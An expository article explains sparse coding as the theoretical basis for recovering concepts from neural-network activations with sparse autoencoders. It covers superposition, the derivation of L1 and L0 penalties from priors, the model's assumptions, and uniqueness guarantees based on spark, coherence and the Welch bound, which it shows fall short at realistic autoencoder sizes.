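# Sparse coding as the theory behind concept recovery in neural networks, and where overcomplete dictionaries fail

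## Activations, concepts and the idea of sparse coding

Sparse coding is the task of writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large collection. Neuroscientists have used it to model the visual cortex, and engineers use it to compress and clean up signals. Since about 2023 it has also supplied the theory behind a popular way of studying neural networks, in which researchers break the numbers inside a network into sparse sums and interpret the pieces as the concepts the network uses. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to produce such sums. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

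### What the numbers inside a network stand for

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list on. An activation is the list at one layer for one position in the input. In a language model, a position is a token (a word or a piece of one), so a sentence of ten tokens yields ten activations at every layer. The model's design fixes the length of the list, n. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, for which n is 512 and 1,024 in the main pathway. You can picture an activation as an arrow in a space of n dimensions.

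The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. When a layer applies it entry by entry, each entry is a neuron. Some neurons conveniently stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

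A neuron can come to respond to several concepts in different ways, some of which don't require a shortage of neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two concepts line up with two neurons and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts. No information is lost, and rotating back makes each neuron respond to one concept again. Random starting weights can also leave two concepts on the same neuron, even when there are enough neurons to separate them.

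The training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

The remaining explanation, which matters most here, is that a network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Under any of these explanations, though, the single neuron is the wrong unit to interpret.

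A "concept" here means a latent variable, such as a topic, a colour or a date, that is assumed to have helped generate the activation. Other fields use "source", "factor of variation" or "feature" for much the same thing. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe a very long list of such variables, mostly zeros, in which a 1 at position 42 might mean that the scene contains an elephant. They admit that positing a process which draws these variables and then produces the data is somewhat controversial, a little like positing a Platonic reality. More modestly, concepts can be understood as properties that one can extract from data, and they argue that their theory works on either reading.

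Recovering the concepts means working out, from the activations alone, how the network represents each concept and how much of each was present. Cunningham and colleagues assume that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth" vectors, and they aim to learn a collection of vectors that contains a close copy of each one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish recovery from three other properties of a learned direction that are easily mistaken for it: having a description that predicts when the direction is active, playing a part in the network's own computation, and being useful for some task. A direction can have any of these properties without matching a variable behind the data.

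### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Recovering concepts from an activation requires an assumption about how the activation represents them. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space and concepts combine by addition. For example, if a text is in French and mentions a dog, its activation contains some amount of the French direction plus some amount of the dog direction. The concepts may be very complicated functions of the input, as long as the map from concepts to activation is linear.

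The classic evidence comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Klindt and colleagues ran a similar test with images. They generated images of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, ran all three through a vision network, and found that the sum of the first two activations closely matched the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair together gave the same result. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but absent from the raw pixels. This is decent evidence that some concepts combine by addition, but it falls far short of showing that every concept in a network is a direction, and some apparently lie on curves instead.

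If concepts are directions, how many can a layer hold? A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the idea that networks go beyond this limit by giving concepts directions that are not orthogonal. The smallest instructive case has three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

```
   v2
     \
      \
       o--------- v1
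      /
     /
   v3
```

Each arrow has length 1, with v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−½, √3/2) and v3 = (−½, −√3/2). The inner product of any two is −½, so reading off one concept also picks up some of the others. Suppose only the first concept is present, with strength 2. The activation is (2, 0), and its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to 0, which leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues show that this works for any single concept at any strength.

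If the second concept is also present, with value 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the three readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The reading for the first concept is too low, and the second concept is missed. If all three concepts are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no concepts.

So the arrangement works as long as few concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues quantify this with an even smaller example, in which two concepts point in opposite directions along a single line. Each concept is present independently with probability p, always with value 1. A ReLU readout errs only when both are present, which happens with probability p², and it explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance. That share is 57% at p = 0.3 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains only half of the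 variance, however rare the concepts are. Superposition therefore needs both sparsity and a nonlinearity that reduces the interference.

Small networks, at least, find such arrangements by themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress five artificial concepts of differing importance into two numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When the concepts were sparse enough, it kept all five in overlapping directions.

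The experiment shows that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and the evidence from trained language models is still indirect. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found three neurons whose summed activations pick out one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases. Shi and colleagues note that this does not establish that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

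### Dictionaries, codes and norms

If activations are sums of this kind, interpreting them means finding which vectors were added and in what amounts. The standard notation is x ≈ Dz, where x is the activation, with n entries. D is the dictionary, a matrix with m columns. Each column is called an atom and is a learned direction scaled to length 1. The vector z is the code. Its m entries are the amounts of each atom in the sum, and the set of atoms with non-zero entries is its support. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m greater than n) is overcomplete. Sparse coding means finding z when D is given, and dictionary learning means finding D and the codes together.

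Three measures of the size of a code will come up constantly. Take z = (0, 3, 0, 0, −4, 0).

| Norm | How to compute it | Value for z |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the non-zero entries | 2 |
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares, the ordinary length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

L0 measures sparsity directly, and k will stand for the largest L0 allowed. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm, since doubling a vector leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged.) L0 is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever an entry reaches zero, so L1 is often used instead. For example, z and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but the second vector spreads this length over four entries and has an L1 norm of 10. L1 therefore penalises spreading the same length over more entries. L2 is mostly used to measure the reconstruction error, which is the length of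 x − Dz.

An overcomplete dictionary always allows many codes for the same activation, and choosing a sparse one does not always recover the true concept values. For example, let the atoms be the three directions in the plane used earlier, and let the concept values (2, 1, 0) produce the activation (1.5, 0.87). The codes (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) reproduce this activation just as exactly. All three codes have an L0 of 2, so L0 cannot separate them. Their L1 norms are 3, 2 and 3, so minimising L1 picks (1, 0, −1), which is wrong. If concept values are known to be nonnegative, the two codes with negative values are ruled out, and minimising L1 gives the right answer.

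### From image filters to language models

Sparse coding in this form began as an attempt to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small patches of the visual field and to edges at particular angles. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance in data, gives patterns that spread over the whole image and mostly look nothing like what the cells respond to. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) required only that a weighted sum of learned patterns reconstruct each image patch and that few of the weights be large.

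For each patch, their algorithm holds the patterns fixed and finds the weights that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on spread-out weights. It then adjusts the patterns gradually, over many patches, to reduce the same sum. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns had become small, oriented, edge-like filters, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges. Three different penalties, including L1, gave much the same result.

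A less famous experiment in the same paper matters more for concept recovery. Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding together a few components they had chosen, including overlapping ones. Because they knew the components in advance, they could check that the algorithm recovered the true ones, and it did.

Their 192 patterns were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on the case with more patterns than dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and making the code sparse selects only those needed to represent a given image. This makes the code a nonlinear function of the image, which Olshausen and Field offered as an explanation for mild nonlinearities in real simple cells.

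Sparse coding moved from images to language through word vectors. A word such as "tie" has a single vector but several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved, under a simple statistical model of text, that this vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with weights determined by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into invented words and retrained the vectors. With a thousand such pairs, the vectors from one standard method had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted averages (1 means the same direction).

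Splitting the average back into its parts is harder, since one vector can be a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by treating all words at once. They looked for about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions such that every word needed at most five, which forces words to share atoms. For "tie", they obtained atoms near "trousers" and "blouse", "league" and "season", "scoreline" and "goalless", "wires", and "soprano". They count the last as a mistake, but the method's output does not mark it as less reliable than the others. When asked to pick out a word's true senses from 20 candidates, the method did about as well as non-native speakers of English.

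In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the internal activations of the language model BERT. Sparse autoencoders made this practical on a large scale in 2023. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. They had first tried several classical algorithms. They preferred an autoencoder, which predicts the code in one pass, because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger algorithm could recover information that the language model itself cannot access.

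Cunningham and colleagues worked on the Pythia models at about the same time and compared their atoms with neurons, random directions and older statistical methods. They had a language model describe each atom from example texts, then use the description to predict where else the atom would be active. Each atom's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. By this measure, the atoms were clearly more interpretable than the alternatives in early layers, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Scores also varied between atoms. Among the first five in one dictionary, the atom for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and the one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

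Such scores measure whether an atom has a good description. They cannot measure whether it is one of the directions that the activations were built from, because nobody knows those directions for a language model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Without knowing the true directions, any confidence that the atoms are the concepts has to come from a theory of when a sparse decomposition returns the concepts that generated the data.

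## Activations modelled as sparse sums of concept directions

The theory begins with an account of where activations come from. For each input, some process settles how much of every concept is present, and most of the amounts are zero. The network adds up the concept directions in those amounts, and anything the sum leaves out counts as noise. As an equation,

x = Dz + ε.

The notation follows the previous section, with one column of D for each of the m concepts. The only new term is the last one, ε, which is a list of n numbers, like x. A trained network normally produces the same activation each time it processes the same input, so ε is noise only in the sense that the m concepts don't account for it. Shi and colleagues describe ε as unmodelled structure or noise.

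In this equation, D and z are the true directions and amounts. A recovery method only estimates them, and the equation does not guarantee that the estimates match the true values.

### From the model to an L1 penalty

If you know the dictionary D and observe an activation x, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a code z given x is proportional to p(x | z) p(z). The prior, p(z), is the probability of the code before you see the activation. The code that maximises this product is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

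To find it, assume first that the entries of ε are independent and Gaussian with variance σ². Then

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²).

Next, assume that each coefficient independently follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails:

p(zᵢ) = exp(−|zᵢ| / b) / 2b.

The scale b is the average absolute size of a coefficient. Multiplying the two expressions, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

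−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + ‖z‖₁ / b + constant.

The most probable code makes this as small as possible. Multiplying through by 2σ² doesn't change which code wins, so the task is to

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ = 2σ²/b.

This is squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The penalty is heavier when the noise is larger and lighter when the coefficients are typically large. Papers that put a ½ in front of the error have λ = σ²/b instead. If the coefficients cannot be negative, an exponential distribution with the same scale gives the same penalty. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) used this argument to reinterpret the algorithm he and Field had trained on photographs. He credited Harpur and Prager with the probabilistic interpretation of the two terms.

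For example, let the dictionary have a single atom, with σ = 0.5 and b = 1, so that λ = 0.5. If the inner product of the activation with the atom is 2, the best coefficient is 1.75. Any inner product between −0.25 and 0.25 gives a coefficient of exactly zero.

The choice of prior matters a great deal when the dictionary is overcomplete. In the previous section's example, the code (2, 0, 0) produced the activation (2, 0) from three directions 120 degrees apart. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, show that when the noise is negligible, a Gaussian prior selects the code with the smallest L2 norm among those that reproduce the activation exactly, and a Laplace prior selects the one with the smallest L1 norm. Here the Gaussian prior gives (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), which spreads one concept over three atoms, while the Laplace prior recovers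 the original code, (2, 0, 0).

So far D has been fixed. The ideal way to learn it is to choose the dictionary that makes the observed activations most probable, averaged over every code that could have produced them. That average takes too much computation, so Olshausen and Field's algorithm uses only the best code for each input, an approximation that Olshausen justifies for small noise. Under this approximation the atoms would grow without limit, because doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. Fixing their length at 1 prevents this, though Olshausen calls the fix "rather ad hoc". He also warns that fitting the prior's scale with the same approximation may favour flat priors, because these permit perfect reconstruction. λ therefore can't be estimated straightforwardly from the data, even though the formula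 makes it look measurable.

### From exact zeros to an L0 penalty

A coefficient drawn from the Laplace prior is almost never exactly zero. Taken literally, the model behind L1 therefore gives practically every concept a nonzero coefficient in every input, which fits poorly with a theory in which concepts are mostly absent. The zeros in the MAP code come from the sharp corner of the penalty. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) note that the most probable codes under a related prior can be sparse even though samples from that prior are not.

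In *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, Olshausen and Millman examined a coefficient in a four-times overcomplete image code trained with a smooth, peaked prior. Its values fell into two groups, one close to zero and one spread over clearly non-zero sizes, rather than following that prior. Olshausen and Millman then gave each coefficient an inactive state and an active state, and learned the width of each state's Gaussian from photographs. The new prior matched some coefficients well, but others still had tails that looked more like a Laplace distribution.

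The cleanest two-state prior, usually called spike-and-slab, sets a coefficient to exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws it uniformly between −R and R. Each non-zero entry then multiplies the prior by π/2R where a zero entry would have multiplied it by 1 − π. Taking logarithms as before turns this ratio into a fixed price per non-zero entry, and the task becomes to

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ₀‖z‖₀, where λ₀ = 2σ² log(2R(1 − π)/π).

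In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for groups of coefficients. This result is the case with one coefficient per group. The correspondence is older than their paper, since *From Bernoulli-Gaussian deconvolution to sparse signal restoration* already obtains the L0 problem as a limit of a model with on-off variables and Gaussian amplitudes.

With σ = 0.5, R = 5 and π = 0.01, the penalty for each active atom is about 3.4, so the code should include another atom only if that lowers the squared error by more than 3.4. For a single atom, this means that inner products smaller than about 1.86 in absolute value give a coefficient of zero, while an inner product of 2 gives a coefficient of 2, with no shrinkage. If concepts are ten times rarer, the penalty rises to 4.6.

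The exact size of the penalty is partly arbitrary, because the derivation compares the probability of a zero with the probability density of a non-zero value, and a density depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying every activation by ten makes all squared errors a hundred times larger, so the penalty should rise from 3.4 to about 345, but the formula gives 460. Olshausen and Millman avoid this problem by averaging over the possible sizes of the coefficients and choosing the states before the sizes.

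Finding the best set of active atoms is also intractable in general. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) starts with a richer prior that has a point mass at zero, but the exact MAP problem is then combinatorial, so the paper fixes the number of active atoms instead. The widely used TopK autoencoders do the same by keeping only the k largest coefficients. The user sets k in advance, so the number of concepts per activation is an assumption.

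### The assumptions inside the model

The equation and the priors together contain at least seven assumptions, and the theory needs some of them far more than others.

Sparse coding depends on the assumption that concepts add. One can test this by comparing a model's activations for four texts, a French and an English one that mention a dog and a French and an English one that don't. If concepts add, the effect of the dog is the same in both languages, up to noise. A consistent difference would contradict the assumption, but one could make the sum work again by declaring "dog in a French text" to be a further concept with its own direction. Additivity is therefore only testable once someone has fixed the list of concepts.

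The model also gives each concept one fixed direction. Klindt and colleagues checked this in a small test on a vision network. Subtracting the activation for "ball" from that for "pink ball" gave roughly the same "pink" direction as subtracting "elephant" from "pink elephant". The assumption would fail if the direction depended on the object, or if changing a concept's value moved the activation along a curve instead of a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report such curves for days of the week and several other concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A sum of several atoms can still reproduce a curve, so the reconstruction may remain accurate even though each atom can no longer be read as one concept.

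When m exceeds n, recovery is possible only if few concepts are active, which is the sparsity assumption. Even with a known dictionary, the guarantees hold only up to some limit on k, the number of active concepts. Sparsity would be contradicted if accurate reconstruction required more atoms than that limit, whatever the dictionary. Evidence from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) counts against the narrower assumption that one value of k suits every token. The paper estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ. If activations are sums of concept directions, this number should rise with the number of active concepts. It rose steadily with position in the text, so a value of k that suits the tenth token may be too small for the five-hundredth. In artificial data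 with the time structure removed, it stayed nearly constant.

The assumption that coefficients are non-negative is much less important. Olshausen and Field used signed coefficients, and L1 can be derived with or without the constraint. A single direction that encodes cold at one end and hot at the other would violate the assumption, but a dictionary can represent it with two opposite atoms. When the assumption is true, the constraint helps by ruling out some wrong codes, as it did with the three directions in the plane. It causes other errors in ReLU autoencoders when the assumption is false.

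The derivation assumes that coefficients are independent, because its prior for the whole code is a product of priors for single coefficients. Real concepts are often correlated; French text, for example, mentions Paris more often than Finnish text does. This hardly matters when the dictionary is known, because the classical guarantees apply to each sparse code, however the codes are distributed. It matters much more when the dictionary has to be learned. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always appear together, each with strength 1. Two separate atoms need two coefficients with an L1 norm of 2, whereas one atom pointing halfway between them needs a single coefficient of 1.41. The merged atom therefore lowers both the L1 norm and the number of nonzero coefficients, and no activation in the data would reveal the mistake.

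A second kind of independence is between activations. The training objective sums a separate penalty for each token, which corresponds to a product of priors, so Lubana and colleagues conclude that it treats the codes of successive tokens as independent. In the two language models they studied, however, the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Mencattini and colleagues make the same argument for image patches. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image. An ordinary sparse objective cannot use this information, because shuffling the patches does not change its value.

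The remaining two assumptions are about how to read the code. People take a zero to mean that the concept is absent. This holds almost by definition for the true code of a spike-and-slab model, but an estimated zero may only mean that the concept was too weak to justify the sparsity penalty. An atom that is inactive on an input that plainly contains its concept contradicts this reading. Mencattini and colleagues show such cases, where the map of an atom's activity has holes inside the object it should cover. Reconstruction can still be excellent in these cases, but anyone using the atom as a detector depends on its zeros being correct.

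People also take a larger coefficient to mean more of the concept. Atoms have length 1 by convention, so coefficients of 2 on one atom and 1 on another don't show that the first concept is twice as strong. Even on a single atom, it is unclear what the coefficient measures. In the prior of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, a coefficient is the total of a random number of contributions, each with its own strength, so a coefficient of 3 could come from one strong contribution or several weak ones. If a coefficient fell while people judged the concept to be getting stronger, that would be evidence against reading it as intensity. The mathematics of recovery would still hold, since recovery returns the amounts in the sum, whatever they measure.

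### Fitting activations and explaining them

People often conflate two claims about this model. The first is that sparse sums of m directions approximate the activation vectors well, which you can check by measuring the reconstruction error. The second is about the network's mechanism, and says that the network forms its activations by combining those particular concepts and that later layers use them.

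A sparse sum can describe data well even if the data wasn't produced by adding patterns together. For example, sparse sums of edge-like patterns describe patches of photographs well, but a tree in front of a hill blocks the light from part of the hill instead of adding to it. The fit reflects regularities that a different process produced in the images.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations sparsely and accurately even if they never combine concepts. For example, a hypothetical network's activations might form a thousand tight clusters, one for each kind of input, with centres that have no parts in common. A dictionary with one atom per cluster would reconstruct every activation almost perfectly with k = 1, but no concepts would ever combine, and the accurate reconstruction would be no evidence that they could. Even when activations are sparse sums, a wrong code can fit exactly, as (1,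 0, −1) did in the plane when the true values were (2, 1, 0). A merged atom for concepts that always occur together can also fit exactly.

An experiment by Mencattini and colleagues suggests that a better fit does not necessarily make a dictionary more likely to be the true one. They generated artificial activations from known concepts that tended to persist across neighbouring patches, and compared a standard TopK autoencoder with one whose penalty encouraged neighbouring codes to agree. In all 300 matched runs, the second autoencoder matched the true concepts better but reconstructed the activations worse. The data suited their method, although they deliberately did not draw the data from its exact prior. The trade-off also isn't universal. With JumpReLU, another common rule for making codes sparse, their version was better at both matching the concepts and reconstructing the activations.

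Fel et al. and Bhalla et al. present their own generative models, which add up points on curved surfaces, as hypotheses. Bhalla et al. also point out that a false assumption about geometry doesn't by itself make a sparse autoencoder useless, because a code that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve their geometry in some form. However, the code may not organise that geometry in a way a person can read.

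The claim about mechanism needs evidence from the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a concept from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. For claims near the top, they require an intervention that changes the amount of the concept and measures the effect on the output. This test can expose an atom that fits the data but plays no part in the computation, but it is less reliable for exposing an atom that merges two concepts. If one atom combines "French" and "dog", increasing it will probably produce more French text and more mentions of dogs, and a researcher who checks only the language will conclude that the atom means French.

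## When a known dictionary gives a unique sparse code

Even if you knew the true dictionary, you would still have to work out the code behind each activation, and the activation doesn't always determine it. Take three atoms of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (½, √3/2), d3 = (−½, √3/2).

The second atom is the sum of the other two, so an activation equal to d2 has two exact codes. The code (0, 1, 0) uses one atom and has an L1 norm of 1, while (1, 0, 1) uses two atoms and has an L1 norm of 2. Minimising either L0 or L1 gives (0, 1, 0). If the network had combined the first and third concepts, this code would omit both of them and include one that was absent. Requiring nonnegative values, which helped in the earlier example, does not help here because both codes are nonnegative.

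How sparse does the true code have to be before this kind of mistake becomes impossible?

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. In the example, no two atoms are dependent, but all three together are, because d1 − d2 + d3 = 0, so the spark is 3.

Suppose two different codes z and z′ produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the non-zero entries of z − z′ correspond to a dependent set of atoms, and their number is at least the spark. Together, z and z′ must have at least that many non-zero entries. So if z has fewer than half the spark, z′ must have more than half, and z is the unique sparsest code. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that this is unusual, because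 you normally have to compare a solution to this kind of search problem with the others to know it is the best, whereas here counting its non-zero entries is enough.

This limit also can't be raised. If k is half the spark or more, you can split a smallest dependent set into two parts of at most k atoms each, and the two parts give different codes for the same activation. In the three-atom example the limit is 1.5, so only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique.

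The spark can be as large as n + 1, and a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries reaches this value with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions, every code of up to 2,048 atoms in such a dictionary would be unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through sets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

Three atoms in one plane are enough to reduce the spark to 3, however well the others are arranged, and several atoms placed along one curved concept could easily include such a trio. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a similar construction to prove that knowing the dictionary may not be enough to determine the codes. They put four atoms in one plane, so that either of two pairs can produce any point in it. Two encoders can then share a dictionary and make identical reconstructions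 while using different atoms.

However, the spark does not measure how close atoms are to being dependent. If you tilt d2 very slightly out of the plane, the three atoms become independent, but the codes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) still produce nearly the same activation, so any noise could make them indistinguishable.

### Coherence and two ways to find the code

A quantity that is much easier to compute is the coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose p atoms have a weighted sum of zero, and let c be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with that atom shows that the other p − 1 terms must cancel c. Each of them contributes at most μ|c|, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k atoms is the unique sparsest one whenever

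k < ½(1 + 1/μ), or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

Finding the code by trying every support is infeasible, because with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. However, the same inequality guarantees that two fast methods find the code when there is no noise. Donoho and Elad proved this for L1 minimisation in 2003, as did Gribonval and Nielsen. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) extended the result to orthogonal matching pursuit.

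Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the support one atom at a time:

1. Start with an empty support and set the residual equal to the activation.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms together by least squares.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the activation to get the new residual.
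5. Stop if the residual is small enough or the support has reached k atoms. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For example, five atoms in four dimensions can have an inner product of −¼ between every pair. The coherence is then ¼, so the guarantee covers codes with up to two atoms. The activation 3d1 + 2d2 has inner products of 2.5, 1.25, −1.25, −1.25 and −1.25 with the five atoms, so the algorithm picks d1 and gives it a coefficient of 2.5. This leaves a residual of 0.5d1 + 2d2, whose inner products with the atoms are 0, 1.875, −0.625, −0.625 and −0.625. The algorithm then picks d2, and refitting both coefficients gives exactly 3 and 2.

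The refitting in step 3 corrected the first coefficient from 2.5 to 3. Refitting also leaves the residual at right angles to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice.

The inequality comes from the algorithm's first choice. Let a be the largest absolute value among the coefficients. The activation's inner product with the atom whose coefficient has size a is at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most aμ. For an inactive atom, the inner product is at most akμ in absolute value. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when μ < 1/(2k − 1), and then the algorithm must pick an active atom. The residual is again a weighted sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies to each later step.

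L1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit, considers all the atoms at once. It looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that satisfy Dz = x. To solve this:

1. Write each coefficient as the difference of two nonnegative numbers.
2. Minimise the sum of all these numbers, subject to the n linear equations in Dz = x.
3. Subtract the numbers in each pair to get the code.

Step 2 is a linear program, which standard software can solve to a global optimum. In the five-atom example, the atoms add up to zero, so the exact codes are (3 + t, 2 + t, t, t, t) for any number t. The L1 norm is smallest at t = 0, the true code, where it equals 5. It is 6 at t = −1 and 10 at t = 1.

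With noise, one usually solves the penalised problem from the previous section instead. A simple method alternates between adding to the code a multiple of the inner products between the residual and the atoms, and shrinking every entry of the code towards zero.

The proof for L1 considers a nonzero change e to the code that leaves the activation the same, so De = 0. When coherence μ is low, e must spread over many atoms, because no entry can exceed μ/(1 + μ) times e's L1 norm in magnitude. If k < ½(1 + 1/μ), the entries for the k active atoms therefore make up less than half of that norm. Changing the active atoms can lower the code's L1 norm by at most their part of e's norm, while the changes to the inactive atoms raise it by more.

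Bruckstein and colleagues partly explain why L1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit have the same guarantee despite being such different methods. They describe a stepwise algorithm that solves the L1 problem and closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit. Both algorithms add the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, but the stepwise algorithm adjusts the coefficients so that the residual stays equally correlated with all the chosen atoms, and it sometimes removes an atom.

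Tropp also gives a more precise condition that depends on the support. For each inactive atom, it uses the weighted sum of active atoms that best approximates that atom. If the absolute weights add up to less than 1 for every inactive atom, both methods recover any code with that support. When any two of the five atoms are active, the total is 2/3. In the three-atom example, d2 is exactly d1 + d3, so the total is 2 and the condition fails. This condition is essentially the best possible for orthogonal matching pursuit, but you can only check it if you know the support.

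### The guarantee at the size of a real autoencoder

Could a large overcomplete dictionary have low enough coherence for the guarantee to be useful? There is a limit to how far apart m directions can be in n dimensions. The matrix of inner products between all the atoms has m ones on its diagonal and at most n non-zero eigenvalues, which forces the sum of its squared entries to be at least m²/n. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and averaging over the other m(m − 1) gives the Welch bound:

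μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For n = 4,096 and m = 32,768, the coherence of any dictionary is at least 0.0146. The guarantee therefore requires k < 34.7, which allows at most 34 active atoms. An SAE of that size with k between 64 and 256 is well beyond that limit. Covering k = 64 would require a coherence below 1/127, or about 0.0079, and covering k = 256 would require a coherence below about 0.0020.

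The number of active atoms covered grows slowly with the network's width n, roughly as its square root. With eight atoms per dimension, covering 64 active atoms would take about 14,000 dimensions, and covering 256 would take about 228,000.

The guarantee also falls short for smaller autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations from the language model Pythia-160M. The Welch bound for this size is 0.0325, so the guarantee covers only codes with at most 15 active atoms.

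These figures are for the best possible dictionaries, and typical ones do worse. A random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 32,768 has over 500 million pairs of atoms, and the most similar pair will probably have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. At that similarity, the guarantee covers only codes that use at most five atoms.

Trained dictionaries can be even worse. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhu and colleagues that they often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, as expected when coefficients cannot be negative. Such a pair brings the coherence close to 1, so the guarantee covers only one active atom.

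This problem is partly an artefact of the sign convention. If two atoms are exact opposites, you can replace them with one atom whose coefficient may have either sign, without changing the L1 problem. But this doesn't help with pairs of atoms that are merely similar.

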